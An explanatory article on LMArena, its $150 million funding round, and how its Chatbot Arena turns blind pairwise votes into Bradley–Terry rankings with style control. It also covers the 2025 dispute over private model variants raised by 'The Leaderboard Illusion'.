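# LMArena's $150 million funding round at a $1.7 billion valuation

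## What LMArena is and what happened in January 2026

LMArena is a San Francisco company that runs a public website where people put a question to two AI models, read both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the one they prefer. The company turns the votes into a leaderboard that AI developers watch closely. On 6 January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Felicis, a venture capital firm, led the round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. The new valuation was nearly three times the $600 million that Bort (2026), in *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, reported for the company's seed round in May 2025. On 28 January, the company shortened its name to Arena.

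### The vocabulary of the announcement

Startups usually sell their shares in stages. In a seed round, the first sizeable sale, investors back a team and an early version of a product. A Series A typically follows once the company has customers or is growing fast, and later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on. The lead investor negotiates the share price and main terms with the founders and commonly buys the most shares. Other investors then join on those terms, as six firms did in LMArena's case.

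A valuation is the price of one share in the round multiplied by the number of shares in existence. The post-money valuation includes the new cash, and the pre-money valuation excludes it. LMArena's $1.7 billion valuation was post-money, so its pre-money valuation was $1.55 billion. Both figures are based on the price a small group of investors agreed to pay for a minority of the shares, not on cash the company holds. The public normally learns a private company's valuation from the parties to the deal. Roof and Drew attributed LMArena's valuation to the company in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, and the other confirmation, Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), comes from the law firm that advised LMArena.

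The company also reported that its annualized run rate passed $30 million in December 2025. An annualized run rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so customers spent about $2.5 million that month; the company had not earned $30 million in a year. Revenue was consumption-based, meaning it depended on how much customers used the service rather than on a fixed subscription, so an unusually busy or quiet month can distort the annualized figure.

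### One battle

Suppose a woman wants to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. She types the request into LMArena's site in her own words, since the site doesn't provide set questions. The site sends her request to two models. LMArena (2025) explained that it picks the best and newest models more often because users want to see those. The two letters appear side by side, without the models' names. If she can't choose between them, she can send a follow-up, perhaps asking for a firmer tone, and both models answer again. She then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows her the models' names only after she votes.

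In a battle, a user compares two answers and judges which is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that set out the method, chose pairs over marks out of ten because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard, while almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. It reported that battles averaged 1.3 exchanges and that 77% of the conversations were in English.

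A vote counts only if the voter did not know the models' names, so the researchers used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, such as those in which a chatbot introduced itself. Speed can also influence votes. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive, told the talk show TBPN in January 2026 that LMArena has to equalize response times to separate a model's speed from the quality of its answers. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, then converts the wins and losses into an Arena score for every model.

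The woman pays nothing for her letter because LMArena covers the cost of running the models. Angelopoulos described this in Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026), a podcast interview, as the main use of the seed money. LMArena buys access to the models at the discounts any large business customer would get. Its income comes from AI Evaluations, a service that analyzes a customer's models using the site's users, which it has sold to AI laboratories and other businesses since September 2025.

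Many visitors never vote, because the site also lets them chat with a single model of their choice. In January 2026 the company reported more than 5 million users and 60 million conversations a month. In the same interview, Angelopoulos roughly estimated that the site had hosted 250 million conversations in its whole history. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reported 50 million votes since the seed round, compared with some 3 million in the two years before it. These numbers suggest about one vote for every five conversations, so the ranking reflects the preferences of people who care enough to vote.

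### Why fixed test questions lose their value

The usual alternative is a static benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. MMLU, for instance, has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM-8K has school mathematics problems. Chiang and colleagues conceded that such tests cost little and that anyone can repeat them and get the same result.

Researchers publish a benchmark's questions, and usually the answers, so that others can run the test. Developers train their models on enormous quantities of text from the web, where copies of those questions turn up in papers, code repositories and forum threads. A model that has seen a question and its answer in training may reproduce the answer, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new problem of the same kind. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without any intent to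 cheat, and outsiders have trouble detecting it because developers rarely let them search the training data.

A developer can also deliberately train on material that resembles the test to try to raise its score. Quinn, in *In The Arena*, compares this to a school that teaches to the exam. Even without gaming or contamination, a benchmark can no longer distinguish the leading models once they all answer nearly every question correctly.

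Fresh questions would fix much of this, but they would not help with the letter to the landlord, which has no correct answer to check against. Angelopoulos argued on *In the Arena*, a 2024 episode of Latent Space, that nobody can grade in advance everything a model might write, and that fifty fixed tests would measure fifty separate abilities and still miss most of what people use chatbots for. Chatbot Arena, the research project from which LMArena grew, addressed both problems by having users supply new questions every day and using their preferences in place of an answer key. Zhang reports in *LMArena*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, that about 75% of each day's prompts were new as of December 2024.

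Live voting also has drawbacks. Clémentine Fourrier of the AI company Hugging Face objected that nobody can reproduce an arena's result, because the same voter might choose differently on another day. Wei-Lin Chiang, who leads the project with Angelopoulos, acknowledged that live voting is more expensive than static benchmarks, which developers still need to track a model while they build it. Angelopoulos also overstated the benefit of fresh questions when he told TBPN that a developer "can't overfit" to the leaderboard. Fresh questions stop a model from memorizing answers, but a developer can still learn what kind of answer voters like and train for that.

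### From Vicuna to Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena started with a group of Berkeley students who had built a chatbot and could not prove that it was good. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stanford researchers turned Meta's language model LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca. The Berkeley students, who worked under the name LMSYS, built theirs, Vicuna, by training LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Chiang, one of the students, told Quinn, laughing, that they wanted to show that Berkeley was better than Stanford.

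Their first attempt used one of OpenAI's models to compare the rival chatbots' answers and pick a winner, a method they admitted at the time was not rigorous enough to be conclusive. Chiang told Latent Space in 2024 that the team then added other models to its demonstration site for Vicuna, the chatbot it had built. Visitors wanted to compare the models, so the students put two side by side. Then they hid the names and asked visitors to vote, so the public, not the team, judged the models.

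The site opened on 24 April 2023. Nine days later, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng et al., 2023) presented the first leaderboard, which ranked nine open models using 4,700 votes. Vicuna came first with a rating of 1169. Koala, also from Berkeley, was second, and Stanford's Alpaca was fourth with 1008. The students had the result they were hoping for, but a week of votes is a small sample, and the team had at first chosen the pairings based on its own guess at the likely ranking. The team wanted a ranking system that could handle many models even when some pairs had never been compared, place a new model after relatively few votes, and put all the models in a single order.

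Angelopoulos gives a slightly different account in his TBPN interview, where he said the project began because one model beat another on benchmarks but seemed worse in conversation. The first voters, he said, were people at Berkeley who received Amazon gift cards. Interest jumped, fell, "kind of sat at 30 users a day for a little while" and then grew. By his own account, he joined a couple of months in to handle the statistics, so he probably heard about the gift cards and the mismatch from colleagues. The launch post doesn't mention gift cards, and it describes a slightly different but compatible problem with existing benchmarks, which is that no program could grade open-ended answers well.

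Other accounts support the slump. Chiang recalled in 2024 that the project nearly ended, because a leaderboard needs voters. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, relayed a similar account from Hao Zhang, another of the original researchers, who blamed a lack of support a few months after launch. The figure of thirty users is harder to reconcile with the vote counts. Quinn gives 30,000 votes for the first month, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports more than 130,000 by early December, or roughly 500 votes a day in between. The average participant had cast fewer than three votes in total by January 2024, so thirty users would have produced perhaps ninety a day. Either the low point was brief or Angelopoulos remembers the number as lower than it was.

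Angelopoulos credits the recovery to Chiang's steady posting on Twitter, while Chiang attributes it to luck and to the growing rivalry between model developers, who all wanted to be number one somewhere.

### The three founders

Three people turned the project into a company in April 2025. Chiang, now its chief technology officer, was in the third year of a computer systems doctorate when ChatGPT appeared, and he kept Chatbot Arena going when others left. In the spring of 2024, friends noticed that he took his laptop to every meeting, gathering and errand in case the site went down. Angelopoulos, the chief executive, did his doctorate in theoretical statistics under Michael I. Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher, and had been a student researcher at Google DeepMind. He told Quinn that without the project he would have become a professor.

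Ion Stoica, the third founder, is the Berkeley professor who supervised Chiang and directs the university's Sky Computing Lab. He had already co-founded three companies, of which the data firm Databricks is the best known. Quinn calls him chairman, while Zhang lists him as co-founder and advisor. Most of the personal detail here comes from Quinn's profile, which Felicis published on its own website after leading the Series A. The profile's admiring tone is a reason to read it with some caution.

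Accounts of the company tend to leave out some of the people who started Chatbot Arena. The launch post lists six names, beginning with Lianmin Zheng and Ying Sheng, who created LMSYS and later moved on to SGLang, another software project from the group. Angelopoulos is not among the six, though Zhang describes him and Chiang as launching Chatbot Arena together in 2023.

### How AI laboratories came to care

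OpenAI's GPT-4 joined Chatbot Arena in May 2023, and versions of it held the top places for the next ten months. On 26 March 2024, Claude 3 Opus, from the rival company Anthropic, passed them. ForkLog, a news site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, reported the change along with a software developer's mock obituary for GPT-4. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *The king is dead* that it was reassuring that the best available models no longer came from OpenAI, but that GPT-4 was more than a year old and everyone else had needed that long to catch up. By then, people were using changes in a student project's ranking as evidence of which company led the industry.

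Around the same time, OpenAI brought the team an unreleased model to test under a code name. Quinn describes it as a prerelease of "ChatGPT 4". Judging by the date, it was probably GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, since GPT-4 had already been on the leaderboard for a year. Users tried to guess what the model was, traffic rose about tenfold, and many of the newcomers stayed. Chiang saw this as the moment the work stopped being only research, because it showed that OpenAI cared about the leaderboard.

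In November 2024, Google and OpenAI traded first place on LMArena's leaderboard, with a version of Google's Gemini moving ahead mid-month. The Chinese company DeepSeek was also testing prototypes on the site, months before its R1 model made it famous in the West in early 2025.

Ranking first gave a laboratory publicity that its own test results could not, because strangers had voted without seeing the models' names. Laboratories could also test private variants, unreleased versions of models running under code names, to see how ordinary users reacted before committing to a launch. Chiang told Latent Space that the laboratories had the same trouble judging their own models that his team had once had with Vicuna, and that he wanted to help.

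The site also benefited when laboratories submitted models. Chiang and colleagues saw votes jump whenever they added a new model, so each submission brought in voters, which made the ranking more useful to the next laboratory. By April 2025, providers had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models on the site. The Latent Space hosts had already asked the founders in autumn 2024 about the suspicion that a laboratory could enter five private variants and release only the one that scored best.

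## How users' votes became a ranking of AI models, 2023 to 2024

A vote on Chatbot Arena records only that one person preferred one answer to another. By January 2024, the project had collected about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, so each pair had received about 200 votes on average, and users could not directly compare retired models with those added later. The researchers needed a method to rank all the models from this incomplete data and show how certain each rank was.

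### What counts as a vote

The site picks the two models in each battle, so a model's supporters can't choose easy opponents for it. It also hides the models' names, which stops supporters from voting for a brand. LMSYS at first paired models by expected ranking but soon gave every pair the same chance of being picked, which spread the battles more evenly across the models.

Users can continue the same conversation after the names appear, according to Arena's *How It Works*, but the site draws a new anonymous pair after each vote. Users can also pick two models by name and compare them side by side. According to its *FAQ*, Arena keeps votes from these comparisons for research but leaves them out of the scores.

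### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

Chatbot Arena started with Elo, the rating system that chess has used for more than sixty years. Every player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game between them:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A and B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead makes the higher-rated side a ten-to-one favorite. After every game, each rating changes by a constant, K, multiplied by the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. With K at 32, a common value in chess, a player rated 1100 who beats one rated 1000 gains only about 12 points, because the formula gave the favorite a 64% chance. After a loss, the favorite would drop about 20 points.

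Statisticians call this an online method, because it updates the ratings after each game without using that game again. The ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. Suppose two models both start at 1000, A wins their first ten battles and B wins the next ten. Their record is level, but with K at 32, A finishes about 130 points behind, or about 130 points ahead if B wins the first ten instead. A smaller K reduces these swings, but a strong new model then takes longer to climb.

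LMSYS noticed this instability soon after launch. It first tried different values of K, then recalculated the ratings for 1,000 random orderings of the votes. The scores became stable, but the error margins were too wide because they still reflected the online method's instability.

In December 2023, LMSYS replaced online Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula but finds the one set of scores that best fits all the votes at once, regardless of their order. Online Elo favors recent games, which suits chess because players improve and decline. It also updates each rating from the latest result alone, which helps when games are played all over the world. LMSYS, by contrast, had the complete history of votes, and a fixed version of a language model doesn't get better with practice. The switch barely changed the ranking, and its main benefit was error margins that properly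 reflected how many votes each model had.

The new method assumes that each competitor's strength stays constant, so LMSYS had to decide what counted as one competitor. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and LMSYS had pooled the votes for both versions. When LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap at which the March version would win about 57% of battles with a winner. LMSYS said users might really have preferred the older version, but the mix of users could also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never faced the models that arrived after its retirement. LMSYS put it back on the site, and its results held up over the first 1,000 new votes.

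Voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. In 2024, users chose "both are bad" more and more often, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This suggests that a ranking based on comparisons can stay stable even as voters become harder to please.

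### What a gap in scores means

To fit the Bradley–Terry model, a computer starts with a set of scores and uses the formula to calculate how probable the actual votes would be. It then adjusts the scores until that probability is as high as possible, a procedure called maximum likelihood estimation.

With only two models, A and B, the rating gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses. If A wins 60 of 100 decided battles, the ratio is 1.5 and the gap is about 70 points. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a record of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties gives the same gap.

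A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above wins about 76%. The gaps at the top of a leaderboard are often much smaller. A model that leads by 10 points should win only 51.4% of its decided battles against the runner-up, an advantage too small for an ordinary user to notice.

The predicted result of a battle depends only on the gap between the two models' scores. Adding 500 points to every score would not change any prediction, so the researchers had to fix the starting point of the scale by convention. When Arena published its full leaderboard history in 2026, the average score of the top five text models had risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. If the starting point stayed the same, the leaders of 2026 would beat those of 2023 in more than nine of every ten decided battles. Almost nobody will test that prediction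 by voting, because the site retires old models.

Every score also comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the votes. If two equal models meet 1,000 times, each will win between 469 and 531 battles about 95% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of about 21.5 points either way on the gap between their scores. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of battles, so halving it takes 4,000 battles, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 18,500. The 60 wins out of 100 in the earlier example are compatible with a gap of anywhere from almost zero to about 140 points.

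### How models that never met can be compared

Battles against a third model make it possible to compare two models that have never faced each other. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 battles against C, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. That puts A about 191 points above C and B about 70 above C, so A is about 120 points above B. At that gap, the formula predicts that A would beat B two times out of three. The same result follows from the odds. A's odds of beating C are 3 to 1 and B's are 1.5 to 1, so A's odds of beating B are 3 divided by 1.5, or 2 to 1.

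Comparing models A and B through their battles with a third model, C, saves many battles, but the result includes the errors of both comparisons. If the three models are equally good and C has met each of the others 1,000 times, the margin of error on the gap between A and B is about 30 points, compared with 21.5 if A and B had met each other 1,000 times. On the real leaderboard, many such chains connect each pair, and the calculation combines them with the direct battles.

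The comparison also relies on preferences lining up along a single scale, a property called transitivity. Suppose users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60 to 40, perhaps because each model excels at a different kind of task. Bradley–Terry would give all three the same score and wrongly predict an even contest in every pair, because a single ranking can't represent a cycle of preferences.

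The battles must also form a connected network. If open models only faced other open models and commercial models only faced other commercial ones, the votes would produce two separate rankings with no way to compare them. One model that faced both groups would connect the rankings, but the whole comparison between the groups would then depend on that model's battles. A model that has won every battle also has no finite score, because its results put no upper limit on its strength.

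Finally, the votes in the calculation have to be a fair sample. Models can have unequal numbers of battles, but a vote's chance of entering the data can't depend on which model wins. It would, for example, if a filter removed more of a model's defeats than its victories, or if a company chose which results the public saw. The 2025 dispute over private testing centered on whether Chatbot Arena met this condition.

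A model's score can also depend on which opponents it faces, because real models don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and one might do unusually well against a particular rival. In their 2024 paper for LMSYS, Chiang and colleagues therefore weighted each battle by one divided by the probability that the site would choose that pair, so that the scores describe what would happen if every pair met equally often. For the confidence intervals, they compared repeated resampling of the votes with a formula called the sandwich estimator, which remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation. They chose the sandwich estimator because it gave narrower intervals when there were many votes.

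### What the 2024 paper tested

The paper covered 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, in 149 languages according to its data table. Each model received about 8,000 votes on average. This was enough data for the researchers to check whether the questions were varied enough, whether they separated strong models from weak ones, and whether the voters judged answers well.

To measure how varied the prompts were, the team converted each one into a list of numbers that represented its meaning, then used software to group similar prompts. The software found 600 clusters, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest contained only 1% of the prompts. However, the team acknowledged that the site's users were probably mostly enthusiasts and researchers, and that questions typed into a chat window might not resemble the work that businesses give to AI models.

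The team then took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on movie recommendations. On the Arena scale, those results correspond to gaps of almost 600 points and about 23 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of GPT-4. Even so, when the gap varies this much between topics, an overall score depends heavily on what people ask. If users had mostly wanted movie recommendations, the site would have ranked the two models almost level. By the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, LMSYS had 1.5 million votes and more than ten categories, including one for coding with 280,000 votes.

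To check users' votes, the researchers had experts judge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who did not know which model had written each answer. They used search engines to check facts and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| Who agreed with whom | Battles against Llama 2 13B | Battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
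|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

The paper concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the difference between users and experts to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors, and most of the disagreement among the experts to questions with no single correct answer.

Much of the agreement could have arisen by chance, because one model was the clear favorite in both pairings. Against Llama 2 13B, users chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. Leaving ties aside, two people voting at random at those rates would agree in about 75% of cases, slightly more often than the users and that expert did. The second expert's figures are better. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, chance would have produced about 71% agreement, and the observed rate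 was 83.1%.

The win rates are more reassuring, because users and experts favored the same model in both pairings, though users did so by smaller margins. Users' votes put GPT-4 Turbo about 250 points above Llama 2 13B, while the experts' judgments imply a gap of 330 to 370 points. Careless votes, if spread evenly, pull win rates toward 50% and make the models look closer than they are, without changing their order. The test didn't compare two models of nearly equal quality. Such close matchups decide first place, and a small bias shared among voters could reverse their result.

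### Sending battles where they are needed

A battle between two models that have already met 10,000 times adds little information. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. The interval's width varies inversely with the square root of the number of votes, so each extra vote narrows it by less. If two pairs are otherwise alike, the one with 100 battles would be chosen about 32 times as often as the one with 1,000. The rule also favors evenly matched pairs, whose results are harder to predict.

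The researchers tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rate of every pair to a given precision took 6,800 battles with random pairing and 4,400 with the rule. LMSYS called the improvement substantial, which is fair for win rates. But the leaderboard publishes scores, and for those the rule made only a small difference, reducing the number of battles from 17,200 to 16,400. Each score already draws on a model's battles against all its opponents, so the choice of the next opponent matters less.

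### Style control

By the summer of 2024, users were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) offered the explanation that voters tended to like long, heavily formatted answers, which some models wrote more often than others.

The researchers measured four features of each answer: its length, and the number of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, they took the difference between the two answers and divided it by their total. A 520-word answer therefore counts as almost the same length as a 500-word one, while a 40-word answer counts as much longer than a 20-word one, although the difference is 20 words in both cases. (The actual unit was the token, a word or piece of a word.) They then added these differences to the Bradley–Terry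 calculation:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + (length effect × length difference) + (three similar terms for formatting)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. The calculation estimates the strengths and the style effects together. It can separate them because the same model writes a longer answer than its opponent in some battles and a shorter one in others. If the longer answer tends to win whichever model wrote it, the calculation attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model.

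Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even battle, a normalized length difference of one unit would give the longer answer about a 56% chance of winning. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

The effect on the overall ranking was uneven, as these positions from August 2024 show:

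| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Grok-2 mini, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell twelve places, while Claude 3 Opus gained six, mostly because of formatting. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its own table shows that model in sixth place both before and after the full correction. In a separate ranking for hard prompts, Llama 3.1 405B rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

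Which ranking is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public may care that people like its layout. LMSYS acknowledged that the correction can also remove too much. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers that may also be more accurate, so some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for quality. Because the calculation uses votes on whatever answers the models happened to give, it can't fully separate the two preferences. LMSYS planned randomized trials to address this.

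More style features can also always be added to the list. In 2025, the team added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, which one of Google's models rated on a scale from very negative to very positive. Arena reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

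Style control began as an option and later became the default view. Arena made its web search leaderboard an exception in August 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. That leaderboard showed ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default because style affected votes differently there. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, still listed the style-controlled text ranking as the default in late October 2026. Arena publishes the text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much it changes a model's position.

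### How Arena computes the scores now

The current leaderboard still uses the 2024 method at its core, but the company now cleans the votes more thoroughly first. Since July 2025, it has limited the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025, it added a filter for people whose voting looks statistically abnormal.

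The remaining votes go into a Bradley–Terry calculation with the style terms. In the code that LMArena released with *Arena-Rank*, battles count for more when they involve models that appear less often, so that a new model isn't at a disadvantage against one with a long history. The code computes confidence intervals from a formula instead of by resampling, which requires thousands of repeated calculations. Outsiders can run it on the votes that LMArena publishes to check the arithmetic, but they can't check the complete leaderboard because those votes are only a fraction of the total.

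The weights make the scores more subject to chance when a few votes have to stand in for many, and Arena warned in its changelog of wider intervals and more ties. Arena now gives each model a plain rank by score and a "rank spread", the range of positions that its interval allows. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire intervals lie above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

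In a sample ranking that LMArena published with the code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1124 points. Its interval didn't overlap with any other model's, so its first place was secure. OpenAI's o3 was fourth with 1079 points, give or take about 6.5, so its true position among the ten models listed could have been anywhere from second to ninth.

In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from a new source. It had been turning 10% of users' chats with a single chosen model into battles between two random ones. These votes were biased toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the one the user had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the calculation, as it does for style. Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, relies on other signals as well as votes.

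Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of being selected for a pairing, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. This differs considerably from the rule in the 2024 paper. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, included an example of such an adjustment, selecting new and leading models more often, which the current version omits. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, enough to give its score a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way if its opponents are about as strong and already have reliable scores.

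Under both versions of the policy, the company says its weights keep the scores unbiased whatever chance of selection it gives each model. The weights can correct for how often models are paired, but not for a provider's choice of which private variant to release.

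## Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing, April and May 2025

The choice among private variants became a concern beyond statisticians in April 2025, when Meta took second place on the leaderboard with a model it had not released. A few weeks later, a team made up mostly of researchers from Cohere, a rival developer, accused LMArena of favoring the biggest laboratories.

### Two versions of Maverick

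Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models whose trained weights anyone can download, at the start of April 2025. A version of one of these models, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had tuned this version, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for conversation, and people could not download it.

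Users found the released Maverick much plainer than the version on the leaderboard. The leaderboard version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Style control already corrected for length and formatting, but not yet for emojis.

It is not clear that Meta broke a rule. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one experimental. But Meta gave no notice that the score did not belong to the freely available model. When asked, the company said that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat.

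LMArena responded with a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted on 8 April. It wrote that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that outsiders could read the answers and see how people had voted. It also promised to add the downloadable Maverick and to tighten its policy.

A user's post from 11 April, reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put the released version of Maverick in 32nd place. The technology reporter Kyle Wiggers noted in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all months older, and that LMArena's staff had apologized.

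A fall of thirty places is far too large to be explained by chance in the voting, so voters did prefer the experimental version's answers. But a developer who chose Maverick because of its rank would have received a different model. LMArena later wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental version's entry on the leaderboard.

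### The audit by Cohere's researchers

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Maverick was an extreme case of a common practice. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and the others came from Princeton, Stanford, Waterloo, MIT, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The paper disclosed that Cohere had entered several of its own models on the leaderboard.

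The Cohere researchers said the study began after they submitted Aya Expanse, an open-weight model, in October 2024 and thought that it appeared in fewer battles than commercial models did. When they asked the organizers about it in November, they learned that some providers were testing several variants in private. The authors therefore had a competitor's grievance, but they also had a record of the prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models, which a neutral outsider would have lacked.

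The audit covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of it relied on votes and rankings that the organizers had published, but these contained no private variants. To find private variants, the team wrote a program that visited the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, roughly 150 a day. The program asked both models who they were and who had trained them, a question that makes the site discard the vote. As a further precaution, it then asked a question too easy to show a difference between the models, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

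The team found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. The team found none from a university.

These counts rely on the models' answers about who made them. The team had 220 answers naming Google as the maker of a variant code-named "enigma", but only one answer each for two of the 27 variants it attributed to Meta. Such answers can also be wrong. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems, which passed questions on to other companies' models, answered that they were ChatGPT. The three months also included Meta's preparations for Llama 4, so other providers may have been between launches. Google DeepMind disputed some of the study's numbers, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*. Nobody seems to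 have denied that Meta tested many variants.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer named the companies in its abstract when it was presented later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The new abstract says that "one provider" tested 27 variants before making one public, which ranked second. This is still slightly inaccurate, since the version that came second was not the one Meta released.

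### Was private testing open to everyone?

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy for a few preferred providers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that the policy was unstated or limited to a few providers. It says the policy on unreleased models had been online since 1 March 2024, and any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It says large laboratories tested more models because they built more. LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

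The nine models are evidence that private testing was not limited to a select group, although Cohere had entered no private variants before this study and launched some of the nine to measure the benefit of private testing. LMArena implicitly conceded that its policy was unclear when it promised, in the same reply, that a future version would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants. The earlier text had not made this clear, and Cohere had to ask to find out. Any provider that knew about private testing could use it, but small laboratories were the least likely to know.

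LMArena also defended private testing, arguing that it helped developers decide what to release and gave users an early look at new models. Singh and colleagues accepted that there were valid reasons to test in private but objected to the number of variants and the hidden scores.

### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Suppose a provider enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true Arena score is 1200. Each copy collects about 1,200 votes, enough for a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of 10 points. About two-thirds of the copies will score between 1190 and 1210, and the provider publishes the highest score. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average about two standard errors above the center, so the published score will be around 1220, or 20 points above the model's true score.

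The error comes from choosing among the 27 scores after seeing them. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, and nobody has cheated in the voting.

Singh and colleagues proved that this happens whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the scores vary at all. Let F(x) be the chance that a single score is no higher than x. The best of N independent scores is no higher than x only if all of them are, and the chance of that is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, which is a smaller number unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single one to exceed any level within the range. Adding up the difference over all levels gives the average excess:

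average of the best − average of one = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

New votes reduce the excess once the lucky copy is public. New voters have no reason to favor it, so their votes imply a rating of 1200. If the site pools these votes with the original 1,200, the excess falls to 10 points when the total reaches 2,400 votes and to 2 points when it reaches 12,000.

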